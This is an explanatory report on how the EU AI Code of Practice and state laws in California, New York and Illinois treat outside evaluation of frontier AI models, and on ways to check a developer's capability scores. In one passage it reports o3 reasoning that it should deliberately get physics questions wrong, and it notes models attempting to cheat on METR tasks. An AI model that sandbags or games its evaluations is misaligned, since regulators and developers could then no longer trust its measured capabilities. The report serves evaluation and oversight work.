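# What the EU Code of Practice and US state laws require on outside evaluators' access to frontier AI models

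## The laws, whom they bind and when they apply

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and the companies that build them usually test each one for dangerous abilities before release. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. To test its ability to carry out cyberattacks, a developer might place the model on an isolated network with ordinary hacking tools and count how many deliberately vulnerable machines it breaks into. To test whether it could help with biological weapons, the developer might give it laboratory troubleshooting problems and compare its answers with those of trained scientists. Since 2025 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules that give people outside the developer some part in checking dangerous capabilities. These outsiders include external evaluators, who test the model themselves, and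 auditors, who judge whether the developer has met a legal requirement or followed its own policy, and who may never use the model.

A developer's score for a model can decide whether the model goes on sale, and with what safeguards. Large developers publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk and that typically sets capability thresholds in advance. The company releases a model that falls below a threshold with its ordinary protections, but its policy calls for stronger ones if the model exceeds it, such as filters on questions about weapons or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy). California's Senate Bill 53 lets large developers choose their own thresholds but requires them to publish how they set them, how they apply safeguards based on assessment results, and how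 they review both when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

Outsiders want to check the score because a low one can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Evaluators call bringing it out elicitation, which includes prompting, tools, fine-tuning and extra computing time. Elicitation can change a result a great deal. A model that fails a hacking task on one attempt may succeed on the fiftieth, or as soon as it has a debugger. A developer can therefore arrive at a reassuring score in good faith. It also has little incentive to look harder, because it loses money for every week that a release is delayed. Someone who reads only the published score can't see the prompts or the failed runs.

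Developers have their own reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access. A version of the model without its usual refusals is dangerous if it leaks, test questions about pathogens are themselves sensitive, and serious testing may take longer than the release schedule allows. The European and American texts differ in how they balance these concerns against the need for outside scrutiny. For each text, the important question is whether an outsider could reproduce the developer's finding or only read about it.

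### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, binds companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market. Among these companies, those whose models pose "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products that others build on the model. Because this definition is hard to apply to a particular model with confidence, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A provider may contest the presumption, and the European Commission may designate models below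 that threshold.

Article 55 then obliges the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, adds provisions on outside evaluators, whom Article 55 does not mention.

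The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the Safety and Security chapter deals with dangerous capabilities. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes this chapter as relevant to the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk. Companies that follow the chapter must always consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

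Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Code gives guidance on existing obligations under the AI Act and creates no legally binding obligations of its own. Signing gives a company an easier way to prove that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose, and the Commission promises Signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that take another route. A Signatory that skipped an outside evaluation that the Code requires would therefore not, by that alone, have broken a statute. But it could no longer rely on the Code to prove compliance with Article 55, and would have to persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, with other evidence.

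Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the Commission's list of Signatories to the whole Code held 21 names:

- AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI
- Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM and LINAGORA
- Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER

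Many of the signatories are small or specialised firms for which the Safety and Security chapter has little practical effect. For dangerous-capability testing, the signatures that matter most are those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has accepted the same commitments on outside evaluation as Google but must show compliance on transparency and copyright by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means".

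Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and neither it nor the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are on the list of signatories. A non-signatory with a systemic-risk model on the European market must still meet every obligation in Article 55, but it has to devise its own way of demonstrating compliance, which the Commission then judges. The wording of Article 55 does not rule out relying on internal tests alone. However, the Commission might find such a demonstration weak when competitors bring in outside evaluators, and a non-signatory has no agreed list of steps to cite in its defence.

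The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models that were already on the market. The Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

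### California, New York and Illinois

California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it with lawmakers, and signed the amending law on 27 March 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the entire earlier article and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

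Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026), a notice from the state's association of counties. The bill is now Public Act 104-0538, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or begin annual audits until 1 January 2028.

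The three statutes share most of their wording, including their thresholds. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That is ten times the EU's figure, so a model can be subject to duties in the EU but not in the three states. A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

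Because of the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing has few disclosure duties, even if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. When it releases the model, it must publish only the short form of the transparency report, which covers items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It does not have to provide a framework, a summary of its risk assessments or a statement about outside evaluators. Even if it published nothing, it would not face the main civil penalties in any of the three states, because those apply only to large frontier developers.

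A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model. The statutes define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except where the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it; Illinois also excepts research. A developer can therefore give external evaluators an unreleased model for months without having to publish anything about it. From January 2027, a large developer's report in Illinois must summarise assessments carried out under its framework, although Illinois does not require the framework itself until 2028. This gap probably makes little practical difference, because California already requires a framework from the same companies.

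All three laws address "catastrophic risk", which is much narrower than the EU's systemic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model also gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

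That language leaves some capability findings outside the definition. Suppose a test shows that a model makes a competent criminal hacker ten times faster. If the hacker directs each step, the model is under human supervision and the cyberattack clause does not apply, however large the damage. If the hacker launches a few hundred AI agents and leaves them to run unsupervised, the clause probably does apply. The EU Code's category of cyber offence covers large-scale attacks in both cases. The state laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer could argue that an alarming biology answer is no more dangerous than a textbook.

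In each state, the Attorney General seeks the main penalties, and members of the public cannot sue for them. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information. A new office within the Department of Financial Services handles these filings in New York, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security handles them in Illinois.

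Secondary sources disagree about New York's RAISE Act because many describe a version that never took effect. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, still defined large developers by more than $100 million in spending on computing. The amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains and the enacted text confirms.

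These penalties are small for the companies concerned. Three million dollars is 0.6% of the annual revenue at which a developer first counts as large. A large developer is liable for missing or deficient documents, materially misleading statements, unreported safety incidents and failure to comply with its own framework. In Illinois, it is also liable for failing to commission the audit. If a developer promises outside testing in its framework, the state can therefore enforce that promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising less.

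In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, called the dispute a potential first test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit against OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

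### The provisions on outside evaluators

The US entries below are based on AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the statutory texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

| Text | Provision on outside evaluators | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, subject to exceptions | 2 August 2025 for the underlying duties in the AI Act |
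| California, SB 53 | The framework must describe how the developer approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards; the transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, except that the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the use of third parties | 1 January 2027 |
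| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, with the report's summaries in machine-readable form, plus a yearly independent audit of compliance | Report 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

Only the European text commits a developer to letting an outsider test the model. A company could comply with the California provisions by stating that it used no third-party evaluators, as long as this was true and it had not promised in its framework to use them.

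### Federal attempts to override the state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or displaces it on the same subject. At the start of December 2026, no federal statute did so. Congress had rejected an early proposal to ban state AI regulation, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, and the executive branch then took up the effort.

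Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the federal challenge to state AI laws that followed. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would be overridden where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the agency can displace state law in this way. Pressure can still change state law without a court ruling, as in Colorado, which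 replaced its own AI Act before any court had decided the suits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought over it. That act was broader than the three frontier statutes.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, is the proposal that deals most directly with outside evaluation. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to House committees on 23 July 2026. The bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. In exchange, it would require every very large frontier developer to retain federally licensed verifiers to assess its framework and safeguards, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

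The terms of that exchange are now moving in the states' favour. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would survive and weaker ones would fall. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the prospects of that version. Trahan's proposal does not settle who would decide whether a state law is more protective, for example whether the Illinois audit protects the public better than a federal verifier would. The Illinois Act already allows a developer to comply by meeting a designated federal standard instead, but only if that standard also requires independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

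## Four ways to check a capability score

An outsider who doubts a developer's capability score can rerun the developer's evaluation, run a different evaluation of the same ability, review the records of the original run, or read what the developer wrote about it. These checks need different materials and catch different mistakes, and the most demanding one is not always the most useful.

### What each check needs

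Reproduction means rerunning the developer's evaluation under the same conditions to see whether the result holds. The outsider needs almost everything the developer had: the exact model version, the tasks, the scoring code, the tools and prompts, and the same computing budget for each attempt. The model version can be hard to get because developers keep replacing old versions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore stresses stable access, which lets an outsider keep using one version after the developer has moved on. A successful reproduction makes it unlikely that the developer misreported the figure, picked out an unusually low run, or left an important step out of its description. It can't rule out a flaw in the evaluation itself, because the outsider repeats the flaw.

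A fresh test is the outsider's own evaluation of the same capability. The outsider brings its own tasks, tools and scoring code, and needs only the model and enough computing time from the developer. Because everything except the model can differ from the developer's evaluation, a fresh test can expose weaknesses in the developer's tasks, scoring or elicitation. It can't confirm the developer's figure, and it may have its own faults. In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, changed 53 tasks in its software suite and removed 15, generally because a description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring function had errors (METR, 2026). When METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the revised suite that June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the model's attempts to cheat.

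In a re-analysis of records, an outside evaluator checks the reported score using the original transcripts, logs and scoring code, without running the model. The records have to be complete. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that they should include everything the model received at the start, each step it took and what came back, and the grader's input, rubric and decision. Records like these can show a model copying the answer to a hacking challenge from a blog, or refusing a task that the scorer then counted as a failure. They can also show deliberate underperformance. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong because it would be penalised for doing too well. But the records can't show what the model would have done with better tools, or which runs the developer left out.

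Document review is reading reports, policies and summaries without access to the model or the raw records, so what a reader can find depends on what the developer wrote down. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, under which developers should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation techniques, the scoring method and the number of runs. These details let a reader spot a weak design or a conclusion that the results don't support, but not a mistake that the developer hasn't noticed. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that even a highly detailed report may not let anyone replicate the results, which may depend on private versions of the model, the evaluation or the scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step).

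| The outsider must hold | Reproduction | Fresh test | Re-analysis of records | Document review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The version tested | Ideally the version for release | None, but the logs should identify it | None, but the report should name it |
| Tasks | The developer's | Its own | The developer's | A description, perhaps with examples |
| Scoring code | The developer's | Its own | The developer's | A description |
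| Tools and prompts | The developer's | Its own | A record of those used | A description |
| Computing budget | The same as the developer's | Enough for strong elicitation | Very little | None |
| Transcripts | New ones from the rerun | New ones from the test | The complete originals | A few samples at most |

Researchers use the names of these checks inconsistently. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) describes an earlier survey that found that some fields use "reproducibility" for work with the original data and code and "replicability" for work with new data, some do the reverse, and others treat the words as synonyms. A company that says an outside group "replicated" its findings could therefore mean either that the group reran the original test or that it ran a new one.

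### What the EU Code means by "reproducibility"

The EU Code follows the first of these usages. The glossary in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines reproducibility as "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results using the same input data" and the same "computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions". Its stated purpose is "allowing for other researchers and engineers to validate, reproduce, or improve on" the results.

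The glossary then lists ways in which a developer can demonstrate it. Reproducibility "may be shown by, e.g.":

- successful peer reviews or reproductions by independent third parties
- secure release to the AI Office of adequate amounts of evaluation data and code, along with documentation of the methods, the evaluation and computing environments, and the elicitation techniques
- use of publicly available APIs (interfaces through which outside software can query a model), technical evaluation standards and tools

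Outside reproduction is one of several options in this list. Because the text uses "may" and "e.g.", a Signatory can offer other kinds of evidence, and because the items are joined by "and/or", it can choose just one. An evaluation can also meet the definition even if nobody has tried to repeat it, since the definition only requires that it can be repeated.

Some of the alternatives involve much less checking than a reproduction. Peer reviewers commonly read a paper without running anything, so a Signatory could offer what amounts to a document review as evidence that its evaluation is reproducible. The list of what goes in the package for the AI Office includes the data, the code and the elicitation techniques, but doesn't mention the model. Officials who received only the listed items could inspect the scoring code but couldn't produce a new score. A public API lets anyone query the model,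 but normally only the released version with its safeguards on, which may refuse tasks that the tested version attempted.

The Code still requires reproducibility itself. Under Appendix 3.1, Signatories "will ensure that the model evaluations are conducted with high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity requires results that are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test and free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. External validity requires results that are a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The appendix covers the evaluations in the full risk assessment that a Signatory completes before placing a model on the market, but not the lighter tests, such as automated ones, that the Code also calls for at set points during development.

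A Signatory has therefore committed to running evaluations that others could repeat, but not to letting anyone outside the company repeat them. The Code separately commits it to bringing in external evaluators. Their tests must meet the standards of the same appendix, including reproducibility, but they don't have to rerun the developer's tests.

The AI Office has some room to demand more. It could decide that a Signatory's evaluation data and code fall short of "adequate amounts", or give little weight to a peer review by people who saw only a summary. The Code's recitals support a strict reading, since they call for an interpretation that serves the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. The AI Office would find it much harder to argue that the list makes outside reproduction compulsory, because the drafters included it as one of several alternatives.

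Developers could make the promise voluntarily in their own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates these frameworks, and one of its criteria is third-party replication of evaluations. One company's framework scored 25% on this criterion. The company had promised to work with third parties to stress-test its safeguards if it judged this necessary, but had not explicitly committed to having any evaluation replicated.

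### An example: 34 tasks out of 100

Suppose a developer tests its models on 100 cyberattack tasks. In each task, the model must break into a computer and find a hidden string of characters, and the scoring code checks whether it submitted the right one. Under the developer's framework, a model that solves 50 or more tasks needs stronger safeguards before release. The developer reports that its new model solved 34 and prepares to release it with ordinary safeguards.

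The table shows what each check would reveal if the score of 34 were misleading for one of three reasons. In the first column, the scoring code wrongly failed 20 correct solutions, so the real score was 54. In the second, the scoring was right, but the developer allowed the model only one short attempt at each task and gave it no debugger. With better tools and more time, it would have solved 58. In the third, the developer tested a version from six weeks before release and then trained it further, and the version customers received can solve 55.

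| Check | Faulty scoring code | Weak elicitation | Different version released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Gives 34 again | Gives 34 again | Gives 34 on the tested version; the same evaluation gives 55 on the released one |
| Fresh test | Probably gives a high score, without showing why the developer's was low | Gives a high score if the outsider's elicitation is better | Gives a high score if the outsider has the released version |
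| Re-analysis of records | Finds the error and corrects the score to 54 | Shows that the model ran out of time or lacked tools, but not what it could have scored | Shows a mismatch if the logs identify the version; can't give the new score |
| Document review | Almost certainly finds nothing | Raises doubts if the report states the attempts, tools and time allowed | Shows a mismatch if the report names the tested version |

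Scores vary somewhat from run to run, so an outsider who gets 33 or 36 has still reproduced the result.

#### Faulty scoring code

The scoring code might check an answer only if the model closes the session with a particular command. If the model found and printed the correct string in 20 tasks but ended the session another way, the code would record those tasks as failures. An outsider who reran the whole evaluation would get the same wrong score as the developer, but one who read the transcripts of the 66 failures would find the 20 correct strings without using the model.

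A reader is unlikely to find the error in the developer's report, because it would describe the scoring as the developer believed it worked. Transcripts would help, and a Signatory must send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. If 20 of 100 transcripts were wrongly scored, five random ones would include at least one of them about 68% of the time, though an official would still have to notice what was wrong with it.

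*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes a very similar fault in a real evaluation. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, tested the same nine models on airline customer-service tasks with two scaffolds, one written for these tasks and one general-purpose. The general-purpose agents scored 13 points lower on tasks that used the airline's database. But the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and these agents often closed their conversations in a way that didn't count. The grader scored only 51% of their episodes, and the system recorded the rest as failures. Using only published records, Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded episodes, and the agents' accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the gap. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the problem within five weeks.

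The same investigation showed how records can mislead. The grader worked out the right answer by replaying the correct actions in the agent's environment, and the system then saved those actions as if the agent had taken them. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct solution. Rescoring old files can also introduce errors, as on a second leaderboard, where the official regrading command misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error. An outsider who re-analyses a developer's records therefore needs the raw logs and needs to know which version of the scoring code produced the original result.

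Re-analysing stored answers cannot fix some faults. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI found problems with two questions in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem was in the grader, so the group could regrade answers it had already stored. The other was in the question itself, so it had to run the models again.

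#### Weak elicitation

Reproduction is the least useful check here, because an outsider who keeps to the same conditions must also withhold the debugger. A fresh test is the natural remedy if the outsider is better at elicitation than the developer was. An outsider with a few days and basic tools might run 30 tasks of similar difficulty and appear to confirm the developer's finding because both made the same mistake.

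The transcripts can show that something is wrong with the score. If the model was still making progress when time ran out in 30 of its 66 failures, then its score of 34 is a minimum. Kirgis and colleagues cite studies in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and in which adding missing tools frequently raised performance by more than 10%. A careful reader may learn almost as much from the developer's report. The same paper cites evidence that cyber agents keep improving as their budget grows over several orders of magnitude, so if the developer reports making only one short attempt per task, the reader has good reason to distrust the score.

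Weak elicitation and faulty scoring can occur together, as they did in late 2025 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% with the benchmark team's standard scaffolding. An outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, tried it with Anthropic's Claude Code instead, and the score rose to 78%. Carlini also noticed grading errors. The team corrected eight tasks and dropped a ninth that had become impossible, which brought the score to 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's account, explains that many of the errors appeared only once an agent was good enough to solve tasks in ways nobody had anticipated. This is worrying for dangerous-capability tests, because scoring code that worked well on weaker models may start to understate a model's ability just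 as it approaches the threshold.

#### A different version released

In the third case, the developer's score was correct for the version it tested. An outsider who reproduces the evaluation on that version learns nothing about the released one. If the outsider runs the same tasks, prompts and code on the released version, the score rises to 55, and the extra training must be the cause because nothing else has changed. This second run is not strictly a reproduction, because the model is different, but it requires all the same materials. Neither a fresh test nor the old transcripts can isolate the cause as clearly.

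A fresh test also fails if the outsider receives the same early version. This happened with GPT-4.5. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen quotes OpenAI's statement that METR evaluated "an earlier checkpoint" of the model, with seven days of access. Charnock and colleagues point out that even with a 20-business-day evaluation, a model may change so much before release that the outsider's results no longer describe it.

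The developer's evaluation could have been perfectly reproducible in each of these three cases. The EU Code deals with all three faults, but mostly outside its definition of reproducibility. A broken scorer is a failure of internal validity under Appendix 3.1. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation. Under the European Commission's glossary, "model" in risk assessment generally covers the most advanced versions and those in wide use, so a Signatory that tested only the six-week-old version would struggle to show that it had assessed the right model.

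### Two hard cases

Suppose an outside laboratory writes its own 100 cyberattack tasks, runs the developer's model on them and reports a score of 58. The laboratory has run a new test, not tried and failed to reproduce the developer's score of 34. Both scores could be right if the laboratory's tasks were easier. The developer's threshold is 50 of its own tasks, so the developer can truthfully say that the model is still below it.

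The developer should still have to account for the higher score, though. If the model did break into 58 computers, it can break into computers like those, even if it scored lower on another test. A score of 20 from the laboratory would have been much weaker evidence that the model lacked the ability, because poor elicitation could explain it. A useful next step is to find out why the scores differ. The laboratory could run an older, well-understood model on both sets of tasks to compare their difficulty, or run the developer's tasks with its own tools, but the developer would have to share its tasks for either check. For a Signatory, the 58 might also be a reason to update its report to the AI Office, if it suggests that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

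The gap between two reported scores for OpenAI's o3 had several possible explanations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that OpenAI claimed a score of more than 25% on FrontierMath in December 2024, and that Epoch AI measured about 10% the following April. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used stronger scaffolding, more computing power or a different set of questions (one version of the benchmark had 180 and another had 290). The model had probably changed as well. According to Dataconomy, the public version was tuned for chat and product use and had less computing power than the one OpenAI tested, and OpenAI's own published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The two organisations' results may therefore have been consistent, but outsiders couldn't tell from the headline scores.

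Benchmarks with the same name may also contain different tasks. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 report used a version of ProtocolQA, a published biology benchmark, that the company had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. An outsider who downloaded the public version and got a different score would have run a fresh test, perhaps without realising it.

In the second hard case, a developer won't let its evaluation leave its premises. An outside evaluator runs the company's code on the company's model, using one of the company's machines, and gets 34. This is a reproduction, because the data, code and conditions are the same and the Code's definition has no requirement about who owns the computers. But the evaluator has to trust the company about which version of the model is running, whether a filter is blocking some of its output, and whether this is the code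 that produced the original score.

The evaluator can remove some of these doubts without taking anything off the premises. It could give the scoring code a correct answer in several formats and end the session in several ways, which would probably expose the broken scorer within an hour. The developer could also provide a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes with any change to the weights, to compare with the fingerprint of the version it later releases. The evaluator could also ask to rerun the tasks with double the time limit, which would reveal more about the model but would no longer be a reproduction.

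If the developer's staff run the code and pass on the result, the outsider has only a second figure from the same source, and checking it is document review. If the outsider watches them run it, the right category is less clear. It should probably depend on whether the outsider chose what to run and could read the full transcripts afterwards.

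## When the EU Code requires an outside evaluator

Under Appendix 3.5 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to their internal evaluations.

The requirement is part of the full risk assessment, so outside evaluators must test the model before release. Internal use alone doesn't trigger it. After release, the Signatory must reassess the model if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as further training or a serious incident. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so one outside evaluation may cover several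 updates.

The duty applies separately to each systemic risk, meaning the four that the Code specifies and any others that the Signatory identifies. A firm expert in hacking may know nothing about pathogens, so a developer may need several evaluators for one model. It doesn't have to pay them all, because a government institute that tested the model at its own expense would also count. The evaluator will normally run a new test rather than repeat an existing one.

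A Signatory may go without an outside evaluator for a given risk in two situations:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model.
- The Signatory has failed to appoint a qualified, independent evaluator, even though it searched early and promptly notified those it identified.

The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an early search. This is only an example, so a company could approach evaluators privately instead, but a few emails in the last week before a launch would hardly count as early. A Signatory whose search fails must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the threshold were 50 hacking tasks out of 100, for example, an internal score of 34 might still be reassuring without an outside check, but a score of 47 probably wouldn't be. The Code doesn't say how large the allowance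 should be. In both situations, the Signatory must justify to the AI Office why it has no outside evaluator.

The case is harder when a Signatory finds a qualified evaluator who then rejects its contract. Read literally, the Signatory has failed to appoint anyone. But the failure has to come "despite" its efforts, and a Signatory that insists on the right to edit the evaluator's conclusions has caused the failure itself. The Signatory would have a much better excuse if the evaluator refused to protect trade secrets it needed to see, because the evaluator would then not be qualified.

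### Qualifications and independence

To be qualified, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the particular risk, skill and experience in testing models, and appropriate information security. If it needs commercially confidential information, it must have agreed to protect that information. The Code doesn't require a licence or a particular degree.

Independence is a separate test. The glossary defines an "independent external" person or organisation as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the Signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be free from the Signatory's control in reaching its conclusions, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". Under the glossary, whatever follows "including" is the minimum required. An evaluator with no such safeguards in its contract therefore fails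 the test, even if nobody has tried to influence it.

A security company might charge a Signatory €300,000 to test a model's hacking ability. The fee is a financial tie, but the definition excludes evaluators that depend on the Signatory, and Signatories could hardly hire commercial evaluators if any payment disqualified them. The company's other income matters more. If it earns €20 million a year from many clients, it can afford to lose the Signatory. If €8 million of its €10 million comes from the Signatory, it probably can't. A bonus for a favourable result would also be hard to reconcile with independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a clearer minimum, under which evaluators keep full editorial control and avoid significant commercial ties and any reward that depends on the outcome. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and recommends ways of paying auditors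 that avoid direct financial dependence on the companies they audit.

A body funded by the developer's investors is harder to classify. Suppose a non-profit gets most of its budget from a venture capital fund that owns 10% of the developer. The fund could lose money if a damaging result delayed a release, but it is neither the Signatory nor a subsidiary. The Code doesn't define "associates". In accounting, the term usually means a company over which an investor has significant influence but not control. That would cover firms the Signatory has invested in, but not firms that have invested in the Signatory. On that reading, the non-profit passes the dependence test. It would still need a suitable conflict-of-interest policy, and the AI Office could reasonably say that no policy is suitable when the main funder has a stake in the result. Individual evaluators can have the same conflict. *Frontier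 AI Auditing* points out that many experts own shares in frontier AI companies, and recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company under audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs.

Free computing credits from a developer can disqualify an evaluator, depending on how it uses them. If a non-profit spends €200,000 of credits on testing the developer's model, the credits don't threaten its independence, because the Code already requires Signatories to give evaluators adequate computing budgets. If the same credits keep the rest of its research going all year, the developer could stop that research by declining to renew them. The non-profit would then depend on the developer operationally, and probably financially too, even though it received no cash.

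A government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, is the easiest of these cases because taxpayers fund it and the developer has no part in running it. It must still have the right expertise and be able to keep commercial secrets, which could be difficult if a freedom-of-information law applies. If it needed engineers on loan from the developer to run its tests, it would also have to explain that operational dependence.

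The Signatory applies the tests itself and explains its choice of evaluator to the AI Office, but nobody has to approve the evaluator in advance. The AI Office has held a workshop on the subject and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### How a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer"

Under Appendix 2, a Signatory compares its new model with a "safe reference model". A model can serve as the reference for a particular risk if it meets all of these conditions:

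- It went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report (the safety and security report on the model).
- The Signatory has sufficient knowledge of its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the Signatory's own models, and for others if the Signatory has everything it would need for a full risk assessment, including the weights.
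- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

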